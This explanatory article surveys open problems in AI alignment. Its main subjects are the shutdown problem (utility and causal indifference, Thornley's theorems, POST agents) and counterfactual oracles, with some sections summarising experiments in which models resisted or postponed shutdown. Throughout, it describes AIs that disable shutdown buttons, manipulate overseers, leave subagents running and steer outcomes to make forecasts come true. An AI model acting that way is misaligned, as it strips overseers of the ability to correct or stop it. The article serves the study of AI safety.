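# Unsolved problems shared by many AI alignment proposals

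## The four problems and how a proposal can depend on them

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. One common definition, given in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intend. Most current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. An alignment proposal describes a method for getting an AI to do what people want, or at least not to harm them. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) collects eleven such methods, all of which use machine learning to build advanced AI. Other proposals start from a mathematical description of an ideal agent and leave the training for later.

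Many proposals contain a term that nobody can yet define precisely enough for a computer to evaluate. For example, readers understand the phrase "what the person would have decided without the AI's influence", but no existing program can compute the answer from a description of the world. Four such questions recur: what would have happened otherwise, which part of the world is an agent, what in an AI's model of the world matches a human concept, and when two things are independent.

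### Models, scores and interventions

A world model is the part of an AI that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes it as a data structure that takes in observations and that a search process can query while looking for a plan. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. An AI that maximises one calculates the expected score (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) of each available action and takes the action with the highest expected score.

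A causal model represents which quantities influence which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the usual kind as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Two operations on such a model are easy to confuse. Conditioning on a fact means learning it and updating everything else, by the formula P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Intervening means setting a variable by force, written do(X = x). The modeller replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations alone, so X no longer carries any information about its usual causes.

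A barometer illustrates the difference. Low readings go with rain, so a falling needle is a good reason to take an umbrella, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a work on learning causal structure from data, writes this as P(X | do(Y = y)) = P(X), where X is the weather and Y is the reading, although P(X | Y = y) differs from P(X).

An agent that picks the wrong operation can pick the wrong action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency one day in five and cannot feel it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause her migraines. Her utility function adds 1 point for a banana and subtracts 20 for a migraine. If she conditions on her action, the probability of a migraine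 is about 0.65 if she eats the banana and 0.12 if she abstains. The expected scores are about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she does not eat it. If she treats eating as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The expected scores are then −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she eats it.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Evaluating one requires more than predicting the effect of an intervention. Suppose a patient did not recover, and her doctor wonders whether she would have recovered with a certain drug. Her continued illness is evidence that she did not take the drug and that her immune system is weak. The doctor has to imagine changing only the treatment, while still taking into account what the illness suggests about her immune system.

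### A pharmacy

Suppose a hospital puts an AI in charge of its pharmacy. The AI monitors the stock, alerts the pharmacist on duty to shortages and places orders with suppliers. The designers want it to keep patients well, leave the pharmacist's decisions to her, and stop whenever she tells it to.

Leaving the pharmacist's decisions to her means, roughly, not pushing her away from what she would have ordered if the AI had said nothing. The log of days when the AI said nothing is a poor guide to that, because the AI is quiet when the shelves are full, and she orders little on those days. The log therefore has the same defect as the barometer readings. To work out what she would have ordered, the designers need to consider an intervention on the AI's message, which requires a causal model of the pharmacist.

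The AI faces a further difficulty when it reasons this way about itself. Because it is a program, it can in principle work out from its own code that it will send the alert. Silence then has probability zero, and the formula for P(her order | silence) divides zero by zero. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which is how to say what would follow if a fixed computation had given a different output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that a little uncertainty does not necessarily help. The AI might give silence a small probability only because a fault could wreck its hardware, and it would then judge silence by the consequences of wrecked hardware.

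To obey the pharmacist, the AI has to know which part of the world she is. Its world model may contain a woman, a login, a phone that instructions arrive from, and a rota that puts someone else on duty at night. Agent detection is the problem of deciding, from a description of a world, which parts of it are agents and what they want. In *Defining agents*, the Dovetail research group is looking for a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where. In an early account of the problem, *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong argued that detection is hard because agents need not have separate sensors, actuators and goals, and because someone could easily hide one in internet traffic.

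It is also unclear what counts as part of the AI. Suppose that in March it wrote a script that reorders antibiotics every night. The pharmacist tells the AI to stop, and it does, but at midnight the script places another order. If the script counts as part of the AI, the AI has disobeyed her. A script this simple is arguably just a tool, but an AI could also build or start a subagent, which is another agent that acts for the AI and makes its own plans. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that wants to save the world and sets up a subagent that only wants to make money, and the subagent's plans may destroy the world to make more money. They add that an AI can start subagents by accident whenever it searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain agents.

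Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to a given human concept. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables in which a mind describes the world. The ontology of an AI meant to keep patients well may have no entry for "the patient is well". One variable may track the vital signs on the chart, another may track whether the patient goes home and stays there, and thousands more may have no name in any human language. The promising candidates are correlated in past records, so the designers can't use those records to determine which one matches what they meant. Once the AI can edit the chart, that correlation can break, because the AI can change the recorded vital signs without changing the patient's health.

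Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopaedia of alignment, reduces this to the case of an AI with unlimited computing power that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an unusually precise definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but people may be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they are right, they may not know how to find the diamonds in the AI's representation of the world. If programmers who know nothing of nuclei define diamond in terms of indivisible atoms, and the true physics has no such atoms, the goal doesn't refer to anything real. A person would reinterpret the word without much thought. The open problem is to write down a rule for doing this, and the rule may have to settle questions of value, such as whether a heavily sedated patient with perfect vital signs is well.

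The pharmacy also has two stock checks on its morphine, a scanner that counts barcodes and a camera that counts boxes. Suppose each misses a shortage one time in twenty. Two events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so if the misses are independent, both checks fail together one time in 400. But if they always fail together because both get the number of vials per box from the same database entry, which is sometimes wrong, they both fail one time in twenty and the second check adds nothing.

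The hospital wants the errors in the two counts to be independent given the real number of vials. The counts themselves should not be independent, since both should follow that number. The wrong entry is a latent variable, a quantity that matters to the outcome but that nobody directly observes. While it stays hidden, two counts that share a mistake agree just as well as two that are right.

Real pharmacies face this problem. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites studies in which a second, separate check caught up to 95 per cent of errors, enough to reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The same guidance warns that errors that start with a confusing label or package often get past both people, even when they work separately. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses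 did more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of checks were fully independent.

The four problems depend on one another. Armstrong suggests finding an agent by looking for the part of the world that it would be most valuable to know about or to change, and the value of changing something is a counterfactual. One standard account of intervention, from the philosopher James Woodward, requires a process that operates independently of the other variables in the model. And as Arbital points out, an AI that is unsure what "diamond" means cannot simply ask its programmers, because it also has to find the concept "programmer" in its world model.

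### Where the list comes from

Two of the four are in Demski and Garrabrant's catalogue of open problems for agents that are part of the world they act on. They explain the difficulty with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her world, is smaller than it and is made of the same stuff, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. Most of the theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The open problems for agents like Emmy include logical counterfactuals, ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that its goal uses a different ontology from the real world's, and corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. The catalogue treats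 subagents as a danger to the agent that creates them, and it has no separate entries for detecting agents from outside or defining independence. Demski and Garrabrant regard all the problems in the catalogue as parts of one subject.

Wentworth's *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022) explains why problems shared by many proposals are worth working on. It imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state electronic amplifier. Nobody had built one, the theories of the day did not work, and any particular plan was likely to meet a surprise. Wentworth's advice is to work on robust bottlenecks, which are subproblems that block many different plans. In 1940, he would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. When a result looked strange, he would have worked out which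 variables he had to control to reproduce it. Such work might have drawn attention to the purity of the silicon and the surfaces between materials, both of which turned out to matter. This is hindsight, and Wentworth says only "might", but the argument does not depend on the example. A subproblem that blocks every known plan probably also blocks some plans that nobody has thought of yet.

Wentworth's own robust bottleneck is close to ontology identification. He wants to know which features of an environment many kinds of mind would come to use as concepts. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) argues that this open question blocks very different projects. One example is steering an AI through its internal concepts, which requires translating between those concepts and human ones. Another is mathematically describing a thing that copies itself, which requires an account of what makes one thing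 a copy of another. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps the same target.

The evidence that a problem is a bottleneck, though, depends on how wide a range of plans someone has checked for it, and people who check for other problems produce different lists. In 2022, Nate Soares checked a series of proposals for one difficulty, that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations far better than its alignment does, and judged that most of them did not address it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts research programmes by a list of problems. The first is the difficulty of specifying human values, with 24 programmes under it.

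### The test of dependence

A proposal depends on one of the four problems if switching between two reasonable definitions of the relevant term, with everything else fixed, would change what the AI does in some realistic situations. A proposal can use a term loosely without depending on the problem, and it can depend on a problem that its text never mentions.

Another rule might let the pharmacy AI place orders on its own, but never for more of a drug than the pharmacist would have ordered if the AI had said nothing. On Monday the hospital needs 40 vials of insulin. One definition of "if the AI had said nothing" removes only that morning's alert. The pharmacist has come to rely on the alerts, so she takes silence to mean the shelves are full and orders none. The limit is then zero, and the AI orders nothing. Another definition keeps the AI silent from the day the hospital installed it. In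 that history the pharmacist never stopped counting the shelves herself, so she orders 40 vials and the AI may order up to 40.

Both definitions describe interventions in the exact sense, and both are reasonable. The first isolates the effect of one message, while the second also includes the effect of months of messages on her habits. Facts about insulin can't settle which one to use, so the rule depends on the problem of counterfactuals.

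The designers can still keep the rule by picking the second definition, but the AI must then estimate months of history that never happened. They cannot leave the phrase as it is and expect the AI to interpret it as they intended. A trial run might not reveal the ambiguity, because both definitions give 40 in a pharmacy where she still counts the shelves every morning.

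## An AI that leaves its shutdown button alone

An AI that maximises a score usually has a reason to keep running, because it can do little to raise the score once it stops. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. This might be only a small obstacle to a highly intelligent AI, which could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

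In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned the scenario into what researchers now call the shutdown problem. They looked for a utility function that makes an AI stop when someone presses a button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and leads it to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise the AI should do its normal work. They chose the button because it is a small, exact case of accepting correction, and did not expect anyone to fit a literal one to a powerful AI.

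They rejected the obvious fix of subtracting points for deceiving people or blocking the button. The AI would still gain from getting its way, so it would have a reason to look for methods that the definition of "deception" didn't cover.

### Compensation for being stopped

Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a job and 2 for being shut down early. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button loses the AI 0.1 points. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so it does. Making shutdown more rewarding can create the opposite problem. If the AI got 15 points for being shut down, it would do best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them.

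Armstrong's answer, utility indifference, is to pay the AI on shutdown whatever it would otherwise have expected. Let R_N be the score for normal work and R_S the score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the AI receives R_S plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[R_N | no press, a] − E[R_S | press, a]

Here E stands for an expected value, and the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9.9. The AI therefore leaves the button alone, and it has no incentive to get the button pressed either. The designers cannot fix the compensation at 8 points in advance. It has to change with the AI's expectations, because an AI that won the lottery halfway through the job would lose more by stopping.

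Soares and colleagues proved that the compensated AI stops when someone presses the button. They also proved that, until then, it acts exactly like an AI that maximises R_N and is sure nobody will press it.

An AI that is sure nobody will press the button has no reason to prepare for shutdown. The pharmacy AI's script, for example, reorders antibiotics every night. Suppose that adding a safeguard to make the script obey a stop order lowers the AI's score for normal work by 0.01 points, and that R_S drops from 2 to −50 if the script keeps running after a shutdown. Without the safeguard, the compensation rises to 10 − (−50) = 60, and the AI gets 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. With the safeguard it gets 9.99, so it leaves the safeguard out. A larger penalty would not help, because the compensation would grow to match it. For the same reason, the AI would not maintain equipment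 that it needs only during a shutdown, or give up anything to make a subagent stoppable.

The AI can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the AI 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[R_N | no press] is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The AI builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. It makes this mistake because it conditions on the button staying unpressed instead of treating that as an intervention. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this.

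Neither the compensation nor the proof ensures that the person at the button understands the situation. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example in which the AI can score higher on its normal work by manipulating the person. Without manipulation, the person asks for shutdown exactly when they prefer it, but after manipulation they may fail to ask. The compensated AI manipulates them and then obeys whatever they request. On average, the person ends up worse off than if the AI had shut down.

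### Treating the request as an intervention

Causal indifference replaces the conditional expectations with interventions. Let H be the person's request, with H = 0 meaning "stop" and H = 1 meaning "carry on". The AI chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

The AI considers two hypothetical worlds, one where someone forces the request to be "carry on" and one where someone forces it to be "stop", and tries to do well in both. Since its actions cannot change a forced request, it gains nothing by influencing the request.

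This removes two of the failures. With the safeguard in its script, the pharmacy AI scores 9.99 + 2 = 11.99 over the two worlds. Without it, the total is 10 − 50 = −40, so the AI now keeps the safeguard even though it loses 0.01 points in one world. The AI also gains nothing from the mechanical arm, because holding the button up by force leaves the coin fair, and the AI expects 5 points from the coin with or without the arm.

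*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a way to get such an intervention without first solving the theory of counterfactuals. A hidden random device very rarely holds the button up, and equally rarely pushes it down. The AI's utility function counts only those rare cases, in which no force on the button can change its position, so the AI has no reason to press or protect it. However, the AI does have a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions until it sees whether the button went down.

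But the AI now ignores almost everything that is likely to happen. In the cases it cares about, the button's position doesn't depend on whether anyone tried to press it. Suppose someone tries to press it half the time, and another agent offers the AI a bet that wins 1 point if a person tries to press the button and it stays up. The AI values the bet at half a point in the cases where the device holds the button up, so it would give up 0.3 points for a bet that it almost always loses.

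Taylor credited the other problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. If the button fails, people may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI cares about worlds in which someone presses the button but it stays up, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing in advance, for example by manipulating those people. Taylor doubted that telling people not to use bombs was realistic, and was unsure whether any version of indifference avoids both problems.

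An AI designed with causal indifference can still mislead people. In Carey and Everitt's example, causal indifference selects the same manipulative policy as utility indifference. An AI that does not try to change the shutdown request can still change it as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

### What staying under control would require

Carey and Everitt therefore define the goal separately from any method of reaching it. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it satisfies three conditions. Obedience means that the AI is certain to shut down if the person asks it to. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means that the person asks for shutdown and S = 0 means that the AI has shut down. Vigilance means that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be better off with the AI stopped. This is a condition on the person's behavior,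 but the AI has to bring it about. Caution means that shutting the AI down would not leave the person below a neutral level of wellbeing, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

Caution prevents a perfectly obedient AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. If only the pharmacy AI had the suppliers' passwords, for example, a sensible pharmacist would never switch it off, so it would never have to obey an order to stop.

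An AI that meets all three conditions cannot leave the person below zero on average. Whenever stopping would be better, the person asks the AI to stop (vigilance) and it shuts down (obedience). In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as under a permanent shutdown, and caution ensures that a permanent shutdown would leave them at zero or above. The guarantee still allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because the cure outweighs the harm.

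Causal indifference meets the definition only if designers assume that an indifferent AI will keep the person vigilant and will be cautious. Carey and Everitt also propose a direct method, maximising any score subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Designers who had that function could just tell the AI to maximise it, and a shutdown button is meant to protect people when designers have got the function wrong. Carey and Everitt accept this, and suggest approximating the conditions with other tools, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits.

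Their definition has all four of the problems in the previous section. The expression do(H = 0) needs a causal model with a variable for the request, and more than one variable is a reasonable choice. If H is the position of the button, the AI prepares for the button to go down but has no reason to mend a jammed one, because the imagined intervention moves the button anyway. In Taylor's example, it also has a reason to stop people from using bombs. Suppose instead that H is the person's decision to press. If the AI can learn of the decision only through the button, it has a reason to keep the button working, since otherwise it would carry on in a world where carrying on scores badly. It also no longer has a reason to prevent the bombing, because a person who decided not to press never finds that the button has failed. The choice of variable changes what the AI does, so by the test in the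 previous section, this proposal depends on the problem of counterfactuals.

S depends on agent detection because Carey and Everitt define it as whether the AI "(and any subagents)" has shut down. If the antibiotics script counts as a subagent, the pharmacy AI has to make it stoppable. If the script is just a tool, the AI can skip that work and still satisfy the definition while the orders keep arriving. If H is a decision, the AI also has to work out whose decision it is.

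Defining "shut down" is an ontology identification problem. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking everything apart could keep it running for days. Carey and Everitt want the AI to stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. Nobody has written either requirement as a condition on the variables of a world model.

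Carey and Everitt's model gives each variable its own background source of randomness and assumes that these sources are mutually independent. Suppose that one day in a hundred, a network fault garbles the pharmacist's screen, which prompts her to order a shutdown, and also blocks the order. If she never orders a shutdown on other days, the AI fails every time she really asks. Engineers who issue test orders on random days would still find that it obeys 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the fault as a variable correctly predicts that her real orders will fail. A model that omits the fault and assumes independent randomness wrongly predicts that the AI will obey them as often as it obeys the test orders. This AI fails the formal definition in any case, because the definition requires obedience with probability exactly 1, but engineers can only estimate that probability from tests.

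### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved that the difficulty extends well beyond agents that maximise expected utility. In his setting an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers its probability, or try to cause one, which raises it. He assumes that the agent

- ranks any two prospects the same way whatever else is on offer,
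- has consistent (transitive) rankings,
- thinks at least one step ahead,
- prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers,
- does not mind when probability shifts between prospects that it ranks equally,
- does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

If such an agent prefers one outcome to the other, it will reliably try to cause or prevent the press of its shutdown button to get the outcome it prefers.

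The agent could still be safe if it had no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem shows how rarely that can happen if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or ranks them equal. For example, suppose an agent may have a short run or a long one, and in each it may discover anything from 0 to 5 facts, with more always better. If it ranks a short run with 5 facts equal to a long run with 3, it must prefer that short run to a long run with 2, and prefer a long run with 4 to that short run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6.

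A third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and gains nothing from a day on which it discovers none. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, and Thornley argues that an agent without any patience would be of little use.

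To be certain that an agent will leave the button alone, its designers therefore have to make it violate at least one of the assumptions. Utility indifference violates the first, because the compensation changes with the options available. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a full history of what the agent does and what happens to it. A POST agent prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but has no preference between any long run and any short one.

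Having no preference between two runs of different lengths differs from ranking them equally. If someone is indifferent between two holidays, adding a free bottle of wine to one will make them prefer it. Improving one of the two runs still leaves a POST agent with no preference between them. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in practice, an agent meeting a closely related condition never gives up anything to shift probability from one length to another.

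In the example with the button, the agent gets a short run worth 2 if the button is pressed and a long run worth 10 if it isn't. Disabling the button lowers the value of either run by 0.1. A POST agent assigns the same weights to the two lengths whether or not it disables the button. If each weight is 0.5, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and disabling it is worth 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 5.9. Leaving it alone is also better under any other fixed weights, because the agent ignores the only benefit of disabling the button, a better chance of a long run.

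POST requires far less of a world model than causal indifference does. It does not refer to a request, a button or a person, and the length of a run is much easier to measure than "manipulation" or "what she would have asked for". POST therefore depends much less on ontology identification, and the designers don't have to choose a variable for H.

The proposal may still depend partly on counterfactuals, since the agent must estimate how well an action would turn out for each run length. Suppose it does this by conditioning on the length, and a run cut short by the button gives the agent no reward. The mechanical arm then becomes attractive again, because with the arm in place, the coin landed heads in every long run. Treating the length as an intervention would avoid this, but requires a causal model of what determines the length.

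The proposal also still depends on detecting agents. An AI might shut down on time but leave a subagent working, and whether its run has ended then depends on whether the subagent counts as part of it. Thornley notes that his goal is narrower than that of Soares and colleagues, who also want an AI to repair its shutdown button and stay correctable as it creates subagents.

### Thorstad's objections

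Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's theorems but doubts that they support the conclusions people draw from them. People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk usually discuss shutdown in reply to the objection that we could simply switch off a dangerous AI. Thorstad argues that this reply works only if agents would avoid shutdown when someone has asked them to stop and carrying on would lead to catastrophe, so it is not enough to show that they sometimes avoid it.

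Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that something has gone badly wrong, so an AI that cares about the outcome may expect to do better by stopping. An AI that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it has tampered with the button after a request, which violates the last of Thornley's assumptions. Thorstad grants that AIs will not always do what people want, but he thinks this is very different from an AI being so indifferent to people that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

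Thorstad also rejects a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), who assume that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. On that assumption, training does not constrain what the AI does in unfamiliar situations, and most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that current models do generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

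The best reply to the main objection is that it relies on the AI having roughly the right goals, and the button is there in case it does not. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. Its programmers expect that they can always express their displeasure. What they tell the AI can change its beliefs about what satisfies people, but not its goal. It may learn from them whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist being switched off, because then it could no longer give people drugs.

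Designers could try to train an AI directly to respect shutdown requests. Thornley argues that nobody could be confident of the result. An AI that learned not to block the button might still avoid shutdown by using misleading arguments, building a decoy button or enlisting another agent, and its aversion to blocking the button might give way when the stakes were higher than in training. Thorstad answers that such training is necessary only if the AI is otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes. That is a fair point about how likely disaster is, which the theorems do not settle, but it matters less to an engineer who wants a safeguard that works even if the rest of the training has failed.

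Thorstad's remaining objection is that POST makes AIs less useful. He reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, and that the agents learned to choose almost evenly between run lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, but a POST agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers.

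Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is hard to separate from the benefit. An agent that extends its run to collect more coins is doing the same calculation as one that disables its off switch to collect more coins. Designers could let a person decide when to extend a run, but they would then lose some of the advantage of an AI that works unattended.

### How current models respond to shutdown

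The evidence from real systems is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models maths problems to solve. Partway through, the researchers told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

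The models had instructions to finish the problems and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent after they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

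Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up on the experiment in 2025. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems until the script ran. They also stopped when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, even though it was that a more capable system would replace them. The high initial rates of resistance therefore seem to reflect mainly how models handle two conflicting instructions, and to offer little evidence of a wish to survive.

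Confusion about instructions cannot explain all of the newer results. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave each model a tool for checking whether a request carried its operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on conversations with real software developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed most often, in 11.7 per cent of tests on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

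In the developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed it was genuine. Some models' stated reason was to finish their work first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 verified one request, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. When the reason given for a shutdown was a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi treated that as a reason to hurry.

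Without the signature tool, most models complied less often. On the set of tasks where Qwen had done worst, its failure rate rose to 47.5 per cent, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model that cannot tell who is speaking risks either ignoring its operator or obeying a stranger. A signature removes much of that risk without requiring a general theory of agents, but it identifies only the key used, and someone other than the operator may hold that key.

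These experiments measure whether a model obeys a request it has already received, so an AI that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have counted as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues gave the models no opportunity to influence whether anyone sent a request. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, so the results are weak evidence about an AI that had developed a harmful goal in training.

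## AIs that reason as if their answers had no effect

An AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, has fewer ways to cause harm than one that runs a pharmacy. But it still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose depositors trust an AI that forecasts runs on their bank. If it publishes a high probability of a run, they may rush to withdraw their money and cause one.

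Rewarding accuracy can encourage this. Suppose that after any forecast below 50 per cent depositors stay calm, and the probability of a run is 5 per cent. A higher forecast starts a panic and raises the probability to 99 per cent. The designers score a forecast o with the formula

S(F, o) = 1 − (F − o)²

where F is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that if the AI cannot affect the probability of a run, it gets the highest expected score by reporting that probability. But here the AI can affect it. A forecast of 5 per cent has an expected score of 0.9525, and a forecast of 99 per cent has 0.9901, so the AI does best by causing the run. It need not want a run for its own sake. A panic is just easier to predict than a calm week.

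### Hiding some of the answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle. On a few randomly chosen occasions, called erasures, the AI's answer goes to an automated system and no person ever sees it. The system waits to find out what happens and then scores the answer. On all other occasions people do read the answer, but only after the AI has shut down with a reward of zero. The reward is therefore

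R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise.

If the chance of erasure is 1 per cent, the AI's expected reward is 0.01 × E[S(F, o) | erasure]. Nobody reads an erased forecast, so the probability of a run is then 5 per cent whatever the forecast was. Answering 5 per cent earns 0.01 × 0.9525, or about 0.0095, while answering 99 per cent earns about 0.0007, so the AI answers 5 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, depositors read that answer and stay calm, and the forecast is right. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out, the AI has a reason to influence the outcome only when its forecast is erased, and then it cannot. This holds even on Armstrong and O'Rourke's deliberately pessimistic assumption that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to release it, because release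 would come too late to earn it any reward.

The design makes a counterfactual observable, because about one forecast in every hundred is erased before anyone reads it. Chance alone decides which forecasts are erased, so conditioning on an erasure gives the same result as intervening to cause one, as in a randomised trial. The AI can therefore learn from past erasures what happens when no one reads a forecast, without a causal model of depositors. Taylor's hidden device for the shutdown button uses the same method.

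The designers have to keep the erasures random. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 41 per cent in crisis weeks, which are one week in ten, and 1 per cent in other weeks, for an average of 5 per cent. The AI cannot tell which weeks are crises, but the bank's managers can, and they cancel any erasure in a crisis because they want to see the forecast. Erasures then happen only in quiet weeks, so the AI learns to answer 1 per cent, and it gives the managers that forecast even in a crisis, when the actual chance is 41 per cent.

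The AI must also be unable to predict or influence erasures. If it could reproduce the random number generator's output, it could usually predict that no answer would earn points, so it would have no reason to answer truthfully. Because it earns points only when erasures happen, it would have a reason to cause them if it could influence the generator. The automated scorer must also resist manipulation, and it can score only what someone measures. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure hides the answer.

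Even when all this holds, answers have effects. If a weaker bank has a 60 per cent chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast, the AI answers 60 per cent, and depositors who read the answer panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the resulting error in a toy experiment where a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 made-up companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8. The only prediction that would have come true is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

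Using several such AIs can bring back the self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the bank puts the same question to two counterfactual oracles, each with its own 1 per cent chance of erasure. If one answer is erased, depositors can usually still read the other. An AI that expects the other to forecast a panic should therefore expect a run with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 98 per cent, even if its own answer is erased. If both AIs reason this way, both forecast 98 per cent, depositors panic, and both forecasts are right. Both could instead forecast 5 per cent, but the panic gives them higher scores.

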